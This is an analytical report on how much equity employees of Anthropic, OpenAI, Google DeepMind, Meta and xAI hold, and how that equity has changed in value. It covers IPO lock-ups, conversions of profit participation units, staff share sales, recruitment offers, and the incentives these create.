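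Employees lose another large part to tax. The US taxes RSUs and the gain on many options as ordinary income, and a top earner in California pays roughly half of this income in federal and state taxes. At that rate, an average award of $42.9 million at the IPO price would leave about $21 million. Any further gain on shares held for more than a year generally qualifies for a lower federal rate.

### A few hundred people hold most of it

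The best-known estimate of how the wealth is distributed comes from Hill, a private-markets investment firm. Using a model, Hill estimates that at $83 a share, about 5,100 employees have more than $1 million, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million and 598 have more than $100 million. Fore notes that the last group is larger than the number of people in Los Angeles with such fortunes.

Hill's numbers have been widely repeated, but repetition doesn't make them better supported. Cameron took them from CNN and Fore from Reuters, and both name Hill as the source. The matching totals in Firoz's *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* probably come from the same model. According to Fore, CNBC reported that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. That fits Hill's estimate, but since 400 is a minimum, the actual number could also be 450 or 900.

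If Hill is right, the median holding is far below the mean of $44 million. Hill puts up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees above $10 million, and the median employee ranks 2,650th, at most 150 places above that line. For the median to be as high as the mean, no more than 150 people could hold between $10 million and $44 million, while about 2,050 held between $44 million and $100 million. That would be very strange, because large holdings are normally rarer than small ones. If the number of holders falls smoothly as holdings rise between Hill's thresholds, the median at the IPO price was about $11 million, a quarter of the mean.

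Hill's estimates are also consistent with the total in the prospectus, but only if the richest employees have much more than $100 million each. Suppose the 2,200 people between $10 million and $100 million averaged $30 million, and the 2,300 people between $1 million and $10 million averaged $4 million. Together they would hold about $75 billion, leaving $157 billion for the top 600, an average of about $260 million each. On these assumptions, 11% of the staff hold about two-thirds of the wealth, and the other 89% average $16 million.

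The share price has risen 38% since the IPO, so a stake worth $73 million at $83 a share is now worth more than $100 million.

A skewed distribution like this is to be expected in a company that has grown so fast. Two employees might each have received RSUs worth $500,000, one at the $58 billion valuation of spring 2025 and the other at the $900 billion valuation a year later. By the IPO, the later award would have been worth about $705,000. The earlier one would have been worth up to $11 million, or about $8 million if new shares had meanwhile diluted existing holders by a quarter. Joining a year earlier would affect the value of their shares more than any likely difference in skill or seniority.

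### How the valuation rose

Investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion shortly before May 2025, $350 billion at the start of 2026 and $900 billion in May 2026, excluding the new money raised in each round. Anthropic announced the May 2026 valuation as $965 billion, which included the $65 billion raised. It then went public at $1.5 trillion, and on December 4 it was worth about $2.1 trillion fully diluted.

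Revenue rose even faster than the valuation in the year to May 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports quarterly revenue of $376 million at the start of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Investors therefore paid about 39 times annualized revenue (quarterly revenue times four) in the spring of 2025 and about 19 times in May 2026. So the fortunes that staff made in that year came from the company's growth, since investors paid less per dollar of revenue.

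Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, when it had more than doubled. The IPO price was about 22 times the new yearly revenue rate, and the December 4 price was about 31 times. The value of employees' shares therefore depends more on investors' hopes than it did in May. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel about 70% of that amount.

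### Selling before the IPO

Anthropic's staff had two chances to sell shares while the company was private. The company bought shares back from them in May 2025 and arranged another sale in early 2026, after the $350 billion round.

Anthropic's employees turned little of their wealth into cash through these sales. Wilson reports $14 billion in private sales at OpenAI and Anthropic. At least $9 billion of that went to OpenAI's employees, and Anthropic's employees shared the remaining $5 billion or less with investors in both companies. So by June 2026, Anthropic's employees had probably received no more than about 2% of the value of their remaining awards at the IPO price.

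Employees who sold early missed large gains. Shares sold for $1 million in May 2025 would have been worth up to $22 million at the IPO, or about $16 million if new shares had diluted existing holders by a quarter. Shares sold for $1 million in early 2026 would have been worth up to $3.6 million. An employee who foresaw even part of this growth had a good financial reason not to sell. Others may have kept their shares to defer taxes or because they planned to give them away.

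The choice of whether to sell also makes it harder to tell if owning stock biases employees. If those who were most optimistic about Anthropic sold the least, they kept the largest share of the stock they were awarded. A later finding that employees with more stock are more confident in the company would then not show that the stock made them confident, since some would have more stock because they were already confident.

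### Selling after the IPO

Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, according to Fore. The remaining 55% becomes available later. MarketWatch reports that more shares will be released from lock-up about every two weeks after each earnings report, over roughly the next year.

For an employee with $11 million of stock at the IPO price, the first 10% was worth $1.1 million and the next 35% is worth about $3.9 million. If all of this were taxed as ordinary income, the employee would keep about half of the $5 million total, enough to buy a house in San Francisco. For an early hire with $260 million, the first 10% was worth $26 million, enough to retire comfortably. Both still have at least 90% of their stock tied to the share price until the 2026 results come out.

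Nobody outside the company knows how many of them sold. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, and up to 315 million of those could have come from staff, former staff and the others in that group. At the closing price, 315 million shares were worth about $31 billion, more than 15 times what the founders sold in the IPO.

The release after the annual results will be much bigger. If the 35% applies to everything the group holds, that release will cover about 1.1 billion shares, nearly as many as Anthropic and its existing holders sold in the IPO. Sales on that scale would probably lower the share price, though a single employee selling $11 million of stock would not.

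### Yearly equity pay and new hires

The equity pay recorded in Anthropic's accounts is much smaller than the total that employees hold. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh. Its adjusted profit, which leaves out stock-based compensation and some other charges, was $1.62 billion, according to Tully. The difference is $2.3 billion, so stock-based compensation was probably no more than that. Divided among the 5,300 employees Anthropic had by the end of September, that maximum is about $440,000 each for six months, or $870,000 a year. The true maximum per person is somewhat higher, because Anthropic had fewer employees during the first half of the year.

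*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. This is consistent with the ceiling if salaries and other costs make up the rest.

Accountants value an award when the company grants it and don't add to the cost if the share price later rises, so an RSU granted at $20 a share still counts as $20 of pay when the share trades at $114. Many private companies also deliver RSUs only after an IPO, and under US accounting rules they record no cost for those RSUs until then. If Anthropic's RSUs worked this way, its accounts for early 2026 would leave out a large part of what staff were earning.

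Employees have gained far more from the rising share price than from new awards. A one-dollar rise in the share price adds more to the value of staff awards than the company could have recorded in equity pay for the first half of 2026. Between the spring round and December 4, the price rose by $55.54, which would add about $155 billion to the value of staff awards, based on their current number. Employees therefore have much more to gain financially from a higher company valuation than from a pay rise or a promotion.

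This is less true of new hires. An engineer who joined in June 2026 with $2 million of RSUs at the spring price would have received about 34,000 units, worth $2.8 million at the IPO and $3.9 million on December 4. That is a large sum for most people, and possibly nearly all of the engineer's wealth, but a small fraction of what early colleagues have. After only six months, most of it has probably not vested.

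Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about people joining for the money. Dario Amodei has reportedly expressed concern that AI workers put money ahead of the mission. Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* reports that the company has been asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question probably screens out few people, since any candidate can guess the answer the interviewer wants. It also can't screen the early hires who hold most of the stock, because they joined before there was a fortune to be made.

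## How much do OpenAI's employees hold?

OpenAI's current employees hold stock worth very roughly $140 billion at the company's latest valuation, or $23 million to $34 million per employee before tax. Anthropic's staff hold more than twice as much in total. The OpenAI figure is much less certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI has not published a count of its shares, and it could be anywhere from about $75 billion to $250 billion. But OpenAI's current and former employees have sold much more of their stock than Anthropic's have, over $16 billion in total, including about $7 billion in August 2026.

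### What a profit participation unit was

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which has no owners, so it had no shares to give employees. In 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that could pay investors and employees a return up to a limit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected this excess to be far larger than what it owed investors and employees if the company succeeded.

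Employees received profit participation units, or PPUs, which gave them a claim on the subsidiary's future profits. Sherwood News compares them to profit interest units, an existing kind of equity-like pay. Unlike stock options, PPUs had no exercise price. Press reports often mislabel PPUs as options or RSUs.

Suppose an employee received units valued at $500,000, with a cap of ten times that amount.

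- If OpenAI's value grew fivefold, the units would be worth $2.5 million.
- If it grew thirtyfold, they would be worth $15 million without the cap. The employee would get $5 million and the nonprofit the other $10 million.
- If OpenAI never made a profit and nobody offered to buy the units, they would be worth nothing.

A figure of 10 times circulated among job candidates in 2023 as the cap on employees' returns, but *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that gathers the public evidence, concludes that it is unclear how employee equity worked. More is known about investors' terms. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and negotiated a separate cap with each later investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to single digits. According to press reports cited in the post, the caps were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have raised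 a cap of 10 times to 25 times within five years.

A cap can remove almost all of an employee's financial exposure to the company's value. In the example, once OpenAI had grown thirtyfold, the employee would gain nothing from further growth and lose nothing unless the company's value fell by more than two-thirds. That employee would have a strong reason to sell and little financial reason to care what happens to the company's value afterwards.

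The third case in the example, with no profit and no buyer, was a real risk. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in *OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026). With no profits to share, employees could get cash for their units only when OpenAI arranged for somebody to buy them.

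Sources disagree about how the US taxed those sales. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for OpenAI staff, says the proceeds are typically capital gains. VestedGrant's *The OpenAI PPU (Profit Participation Unit)* claims that OpenAI structured its 2024 sales as wage payments, which would raise the tax rate by 17 to 22 percentage points, or about $2 million on a $10 million sale. Aspiriant is probably more reliable because it advises people who hold these units, but neither account is official. The newer RSUs may be taxed as ordinary income, as at Anthropic, once a sale or IPO makes them payable, and the company often sells some of the shares to cover the tax.

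### How the units became shares

OpenAI restructured on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with equity now owns the same type of ordinary stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value. The restructuring therefore ended the caps. If the employee in the example had reached the $5 million limit and the units converted without any reduction, the holding would have risen to $15 million. *Our structure* does not give the conversion rate, so it is unclear whether any employee gained this much.

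When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees and all other investors shared the remaining 47%. That figure is only an upper limit on the employees' share because it includes the investors' holdings.

The best estimate of the staff's own share comes from a report by The Information, which Reuters summarized in *OpenAI earmarks $50 billion for employee stock grant pool, The Information reports* (2026). It said OpenAI had given out $80 billion of vested equity, or 16% of a company then valued at $500 billion, and had set aside another 10% for employee grants in autumn 2025. Together these come to 26%, which fits within the 47%. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

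A more detailed ownership table that circulated online in spring 2026 is better treated as somebody's guess than as the leak some people described. The document itself is labeled "estimated/reconstructed", according to The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026).

The Foundation also has a right to extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This would give the Foundation part of the gain above the tenfold mark, at the expense of staff and other shareholders, so it works like a much weaker version of the old cap. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's rights to shares were worth $26.8 billion, on top of $140.2 billion of stock, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

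### How the valuation rose

OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026. An employee's stock did not grow quite as fast, because each fundraising round created new shares for investors. The factor by which an existing share grew between two rounds is the new valuation minus the new money, all divided by the old valuation. The last column of the table applies this formula to stock worth $1 million in October 2024. The calculation assumes that PPUs converted into shares without loss and leaves out dilution from new staff awards.

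| Date | Valuation | New money raised | Value of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $6.6 billion | $1.00 million |
| Spring 2025 | $300 billion | $40 billion | $1.66 million |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | None (staff share sale) | $2.76 million |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $122 billion | $4.03 million |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $15 billion so far | $5.84 million |

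The March round began in February, when OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Further investors brought the total to $122 billion.

Several reports support the latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported on November 7, citing a source, that OpenAI had raised $11 billion. Five days later the total had reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the round was still open and valued the company at almost one and a half times the March figure (the exact ratio is 1.47).

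The price was still being negotiated. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that in September investors had offered $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The price is also based on a small sale, since the $15 billion raised by mid-November is only 1.2% of the company.

### Stock pay in 2025

OpenAI's stock-based compensation across roughly 4,000 employees averaged about $1.5 million each in 2025, a record for a technology start-up. The Wall Street Journal based the figure on financial data shown to investors and an analysis by the pay-research firm Equilar. Total stock-based compensation equaled 46.2% of revenue, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* notes that OpenAI's numbers for 2025 were projections.

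The revenue projections seem to have been close. An average of $1.5 million for 4,000 people comes to $6 billion, which is about 46.2% of the $13.07 billion in revenue in the leaked accounts. But Edwards's summary of the accounts doesn't list stock-based compensation separately, so it can't confirm that part of the projections.

For most employees, equity is worth much more than salary. Fore reports that salaries for many OpenAI jobs start at a little over $200,000, about a seventh of the average equity cost. OpenAI also offers equity to people who assess AI risk. According to the news digest Particle News, it advertised the senior post of head of preparedness at $555,000 plus equity.

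NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* warns that pay may vary considerably around the $1.5 million average. The average would still be $1.5 million if 400 researchers averaged $8 million and the other 3,600 employees averaged about $780,000.

The average also omits later gains, as it does at Anthropic. An employee who received $1.5 million of stock in October 2025 would have about $3.2 million at the November 2026 valuation, but the extra $1.7 million does not appear as pay.

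Reports of OpenAI's future stock pay contradict one another, although they all trace back to the same Journal article. The Decoder reports that the cost will rise by $3 billion every year through 2030, which would bring it to about $21 billion. Calcalist's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* reports a total increase of $3 billion by 2030, which would bring it to about $9 billion. Particle News reports spending of $3 billion a year, which is almost certainly a mistake, since OpenAI was already spending twice that in 2025. The Decoder's version is the most plausible, given how fast the company has been growing.

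### Vesting and the August 2025 bonuses

In late 2025, OpenAI told employees it was ending the six-month wait before their equity began to vest. A new engineer with $2 million of stock vesting evenly each month over four years would now keep about $208,000 if they left after five months, instead of nothing under the old rule. Calcalist describes the old rule as a six-month wait to exercise options, but most employees had PPUs, which did not need to be exercised.

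The change means new employees lose less stock if they leave early, so unvested stock gives them slightly less reason to stay. It makes almost no difference to people who have been at the company for years. OpenAI probably made the change to attract recruits, since a new hire who dislikes the job or loses it no longer risks leaving without any stock.

In August 2025, OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to its research and engineering teams. Some people received several million dollars, according to Calcalist. Meta had been recruiting aggressively that summer and had hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

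### What staff have sold

Wilson's figure of at least $9 billion for OpenAI's employees and the $14 billion total for both companies exclude OpenAI's largest sale, which came after June 2026. The table lists the three largest sales.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Buyer | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | About 400 current and former staff with awards over two years old | $10 million |
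| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors | Staff who had held their equity for two years; about 600 sold | $30 million |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself | Current and former staff | Not reported |

The sales of December 2024 and October 2025 account for about $8 billion of the $9 billion. The other sales, including those in 2023 and early 2024, were much smaller and may have raised as little as $1 billion in total.

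The $6.6 billion employee share sale must have taken place in October 2025, the date given in 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), rather than October 2024, the date given in 李's *IPO前再套现*. The sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, but investors valued it at only $157 billion in October 2024. The earlier date probably arose because OpenAI itself raised $6.6 billion from investors that month.

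#### December 2024

*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that SoftBank offered $210 per share. The stock eligible for sale was worth $2 billion, an average of $5 million for each of the roughly 400 people who qualified. OpenAI then had more than 2,000 employees, so most staff could not take part.

Current employees could all sell up to the $10 million limit, while former employees could count on selling only $2 million if too many people wanted to sell. Earlier rules were harsher and penalised former employees who joined competitors, but OpenAI changed them in June 2024 after criticism.

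Goldman points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic seemed to qualify for this sale if they still owned any OpenAI stock. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees took part. If the three kept some, they have had a financial stake in their main competitor as well as in their own company.

#### October 2025

About 75 people reached the $30 million limit in this sale, and another 525 sold an average of $8.3 million each, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Together they sold $6.6 billion of shares. The planned buyers included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer Investment Group, according to Fortune (2025).

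The two-year rule excluded most of the workforce. OpenAI had grown from a little over 2,000 employees in December 2024 to about 4,000 in 2025, so around half of them had been there for less than a year. 36氪 also reports that the rule excluded everyone who joined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but two years before the sale was October 2023, so people who joined in the first ten months or so after the release should have qualified.

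The sale therefore widened the gap between early and late employees. Someone who sold $30 million of stock has enough money for life even if OpenAI fails. A colleague who joined in 2024 may have had stock worth millions on paper but been unable to sell any of it. If both work on safety, the newer employee could be more worried about a fall in OpenAI's value despite having far less stock.

Employees who sold early missed large gains. Stock sold for $10 million in December 2024 would be worth about $58 million at the November 2026 valuation, and stock sold for $30 million in October 2025 would be worth about $63 million.

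#### August 2026

This time OpenAI bought the stock itself. 金融界 reports that the company used the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round and had been preparing the sale since that round closed. OpenAI spent $7 billion, equal to almost 6% of what it raised in March.

A sale to outside buyers gives some evidence of what investors think the stock is worth. In August, OpenAI organised the sale and bought the shares itself, so the price was not an independent test of their value. If anything, the price was low, since the November round valued the same shares about 45% higher.

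Staff may have to rely on such sales for some time. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reports that Altman later said it would not happen this year. Until OpenAI goes public, it decides when its employees can sell, who qualifies and how much each person can sell. Anthropic partly gave up this power over its staff when its shares began trading.

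### An estimate of what staff hold now

The estimate below starts from the reported $80 billion of vested equity in autumn 2025 and adjusts it to the $1.25 trillion valuation. At that valuation, an existing share is worth about 2.1 times as much as it was in autumn 2025.

| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity, autumn 2025 | 16% of $500 billion | $80 billion |
| Subtract Brockman and Sutskever | Their stakes were part of the $80 billion | −$22 billion |
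| Update to November 2026 | Each share rose by a factor of 2.1 | $123 billion |
| Subtract the August 2026 sale | $7 billion of stock, at its November value | −$10 billion |
| Add awards from the 10% pool | OpenAI has granted half of the pool | +$53 billion |
| All staff, current and former | | $166 billion |
| Subtract former staff | They own a quarter of the vested stock | −$28 billion |
| Current staff | | $138 billion |

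Including the founders Brockman and Sutskever in an average would make ordinary employees look much richer than they are. At the October 2025 price, the two founders' combined equity was worth about $22 billion, more than a quarter of the equity that OpenAI had given out. This estimate comes from adjusting $25 billion for Brockman, the middle of the range from his testimony, and $7 billion for Sutskever to that price.

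Dividing $138 billion by the 4,000 employees OpenAI had in 2025 gives about $34 million each. OpenAI has been hiring since then. If it now has 6,000 employees, the average is $23 million.

The two weakest assumptions are that OpenAI has granted half of the pool and that former staff hold a quarter of the vested stock, since neither has direct evidence. If OpenAI has granted nothing from the pool and the October 2025 sale should also be subtracted from the $80 billion, current staff would hold about $74 billion, or $12 million each for 6,000 people. If instead OpenAI has granted the whole pool, former staff own only a tenth of the vested stock, and the $80 billion never included the two founders, current staff would hold about $249 billion, or $62 million each for 4,000 people. The average OpenAI employee would have as much as the average Anthropic employee, about $59 million, only near that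 upper end.

The median OpenAI employee probably holds far less than the mean. An engineer who joined in October 2025 with a $3 million award would have about $6.3 million now, most of it unvested. If that is typical of recent hires, and recent hires make up at least half the staff, the median employee holds less than $10 million.

A 30% fall in OpenAI's valuation would cost the average employee between $7 million and $10 million, several times the average yearly stock award. As at Anthropic, the share price matters far more to staff than new awards, since a rise of less than 5% is worth more to them than all the equity pay recorded in 2025.

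### What an OpenAI S-1 would reveal

OpenAI's S-1 would replace most of these assumptions with numbers. It would give the total number of shares and the number of RSUs and options outstanding, which would show how much of the pool OpenAI has granted. It would also report stock-based compensation for 2025 and the cost of awards not yet vested. The notes to the accounts would probably explain how PPUs became shares.

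The filing's ownership table would list the holdings of directors and top executives, including any grant to Altman. It would also show whether Brockman's stake is closer to $20 billion or $30 billion. The filing would describe the lock-up, which determines when staff could first sell on the open market.

Regulators may already have many of these figures, because OpenAI sent them its draft filing in June. US rules require a company that files confidentially to publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares. Even then, the median employee's stake would still have to be estimated, as it is at Anthropic, because companies don't have to disclose how stock is spread among ordinary employees. Sutskever's current holding might not appear either, because he has left OpenAI and owns about 0.8%, below the 5% threshold for listing outside shareholders in the ownership table.

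## What do Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI staff stand to gain?

Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI own stock in companies that also sell advertising, cloud computing or rocket launches, so its value usually depends less on AI than the value of Anthropic or OpenAI stock does. Some still stand to make a great deal of money. Newspapers reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a few researchers $200 million or more, though Meta disputed such reports. xAI's staff now hold SpaceX stock, which is worth about 25% more than when the two companies merged in February 2026.

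### How a $5 million holding responds to AI news

Google DeepMind pays its researchers partly in RSUs of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet is publicly traded, so researchers can sell their shares soon after they vest. If a researcher receives $5 million of RSUs that vest in equal quarterly parts over four years, and sells each batch as it vests, then at a constant share price only $2.5 million still depends on Alphabet's share price after two years. Anthropic's lock-up let an employee with $5 million of vested stock sell only $500,000 of it on the first day of trading.

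Alphabet stock also reacts less to AI news. The table again uses the assumption that AI models make up a fifth of Alphabet's value, along with a new one that search advertising makes up half. Nobody outside the company can check these proportions, because Alphabet's AI business has no share price of its own.

| News | $5 million in Alphabet | $5 million in a company that sells only AI |
|---|---|---|
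| A new law delays model releases, and AI businesses lose 30% of their value | −$300,000 | −$1.5 million |
| AI businesses double in value | +$1 million | +$5 million |
| AI businesses gain 50%, but chatbots draw users away from search, which loses 20% | No change | +$2.5 million |

In the last case, AI advances quickly but the DeepMind researcher gains nothing, because Google's losses in search cancel its gains in AI. Google also bought Anthropic stock at the IPO price, so DeepMind's staff benefit slightly from Anthropic's success.

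If owning stock makes people play down the dangers of AI, the effect should be weaker at DeepMind than at Anthropic for employees with equally large holdings. But DeepMind researchers' careers and reputations still depend on AI.

### Why researchers leave DeepMind

Alphabet publishes what it pays only a few top executives, so nobody outside the company has a reliable figure for a typical DeepMind researcher's pay. Hiring and departures give some indirect evidence of how that pay compares with pay elsewhere. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites data from Zeki, a company that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers through public information. In spring 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only two for each departure.

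Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both companies were still private, and current and former staff told Nolan that pre-IPO stock was part of the attraction. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure work, moved to Anthropic in June. His terms are not public, but any Anthropic RSUs granted at the spring price of $58.90 would have almost doubled in value by December 4.

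Another 21% went to Meta, which is already publicly traded, so the hope of an IPO can't explain those moves. Staff also mentioned cash offers, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Researchers who had joined to do open-ended science disliked being moved to commercial work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and DeepMind had made it harder to publish. In August, Demis Hassabis handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became chairman.

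DeepMind slows some departures with non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival for a set time after they leave. Researchers on Gemini often face six-month bans and senior researchers up to a year, according to former employees' accounts summarised by TechSpot. Some receive full pay during this period, an arrangement called "garden leave". Google defends the clauses as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). The clauses matter mainly in Britain, because courts there enforce them if they are reasonable, while California bans them.

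Garden leave can cost a researcher millions of dollars, even at full pay. Someone who spent the year from spring 2025 on leave, and so received a $500,000 Anthropic award in spring 2026 instead of spring 2025, could have missed about $7 million in gains by the IPO.

### Leaving to start a new laboratory

Founding a company offers a much larger stake than Alphabet is likely to give. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence. Nolan reports that the company raised $1.1 billion and is now valued at $5.1 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors own about 22%, which leaves about $4 billion on paper for Silver, any co-founders and the staff. How they divide it is not public, and neither are the founders' stakes in Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and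 three colleagues left to start in August 2026. Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, both started by former OpenAI leaders, are also private and don't have to publish their founders' stakes.

### Hiring a start-up's leaders without buying it

Large companies sometimes hire a start-up's leaders and best researchers and pay the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up continues with its remaining staff. Google made such deals with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 and the coding company Windsurf in 2025.

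Google DeepMind agreed to pay Contextual AI about $100 million and to hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) attributes these terms to unnamed people. The payment is less than $5 million per person hired, but it goes to the start-up, and the recruits negotiate their own pay with Google.

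Ordinary staff can gain little from such deals because investors often have the right to get their money back first. Suppose a start-up has raised $80 million on those terms, receives a $100 million licence fee and pays all of it out. The investors take $80 million, and employees who own a fifth of the common shares split $4 million of the remaining $20 million. If the start-up instead keeps the fee to stay in business, the employees receive nothing at the time, and the colleagues most likely to make their shares valuable have left.

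To recruit Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, Meta invested billions of dollars for 49% of Scale and put him in charge of Meta's AI work, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Buying shares can pay existing shareholders directly, including staff, whereas a licence fee reaches them only if the start-up pays it out.

People hired through these deals don't always stay long. Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI and returned to Google through the 2024 deal, left for OpenAI in June 2026.

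### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and recruited for it from OpenAI, Google and Apple. The best-known figures for its offers all come from press reports.

| Recipient | Reported amount | Period | Reported terms | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang, from Apple | More than $200 million | Several years | Mostly stock, much of it dependent on performance and staying | Bloomberg |
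| Matt Deitke, aged 24 | $250 million | Four years | Up to $100 million in the first year | The New York Times |
| Unnamed top recruits | Up to $300 million | Four years | More than $100 million in the first year for some | Wired |
| Andrew Tulloch, from Thinking Machines | Up to $1.5 billion | At least six years | Included bonuses; he turned it down | The Wall Street Journal |

The $1.5 billion figure is the least useful because nobody received it. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, but he may have accepted quite different terms.

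Meta disputed the $300 million figure. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called such statements false and said that others had "misrepresented" its pay packages "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the company was hiring for a small number of leadership roles and that those people "do command a premium". These statements suggest that Meta made some very large offers, but to far fewer people than the headlines implied. Neither statement covers what Meta pays its other AI researchers. The offers still raised pay elsewhere, including through OpenAI's bonuses that August.

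Reports also disagree about how firmly Meta committed to paying its recruits. Fortune (2025) describes stock grants that often vest immediately. According to TipRanks, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, much of the money depends on performance targets and years of service, and recruits may not receive all of it if they leave early or the stock does badly. Someone with $160 million of stock vesting evenly over four years would forfeit $120 million by leaving after one year, but nothing if it had all vested on arrival.

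Even someone with a package this large can have less exposure to AI than many Anthropic employees. Suppose AI models account for a fifth of Meta's value. If AI businesses then lose 30% of their value, Meta's shares fall by 6%, and a Meta researcher with $150 million of unvested stock loses $9 million. An Anthropic employee with $30 million of stock loses the same amount, and the average Anthropic employee, with $59 million, loses almost twice as much. The gap would narrow if investors came to think that Meta's advertising business couldn't survive without leading AI models.

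Once Meta has paid the researcher's cash bonus, the value of that money doesn't depend on how well AI does. Someone who keeps $50 million after tax in the first year is rich either way and can afford to quit.

### What Meta's top executives get

The evidence is much better for Meta's senior executives, because the company had to report their awards to regulators. In March 2026 it gave stock options to six of them, including Bosworth and the finance chief, Susan Li, according to The Standard's *Meta boosts top executives pay with stock options*. Most also received additional restricted stock, worth $170 million in total. Chen and Yu say in *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* that almost $1 billion of the plan depends on the share price.

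The options pay nothing unless Meta's share price reaches $1,116.08, about twice its level when the company granted them. The last batch requires a price of $3,727.12, which would make Meta worth $9 trillion, and all the options expire in March 2031 (The Next Web (2026)). The share price would have to grow about 46% a year to reach the highest target in five years.

Options like these reward risk-taking. They would pay nothing if Meta's shares rose by 80% and stayed there until 2031, just as if the shares had fallen by 80%. An executive thinking only of the options would prefer a risky AI strategy with a small chance of tripling the share price over a safe one that would raise it by half. The restricted stock discourages such risks, because it loses value whenever the share price falls.

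### How xAI equity became SpaceX stock

Some of xAI's staff have had their equity converted twice. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and each RSU in X became an RSU for 2.776 xAI shares. SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. SpaceX then split each of its shares into five in May. One old xAI share is now 0.7165 of a SpaceX share, and one old X RSU now covers about 1.99 SpaceX shares.

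Options and unvested RSUs converted at the same ratio and kept their vesting dates. SpaceX adjusted the exercise prices so that nobody gained or lost in the exchange. After the split, an option to buy one xAI share for $20 had become an option to buy 0.7165 of a SpaceX share at $27.91 per share, so exercising it still cost $20.

The filing shows that anyone with vested xAI options or RSUs could also take cash. Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*, described this as an offer of $75.46 a share to some xAI executives. SpaceX paid xAI's shareholders $2.9 billion in cash in the merger but did not report how much of this went to staff.

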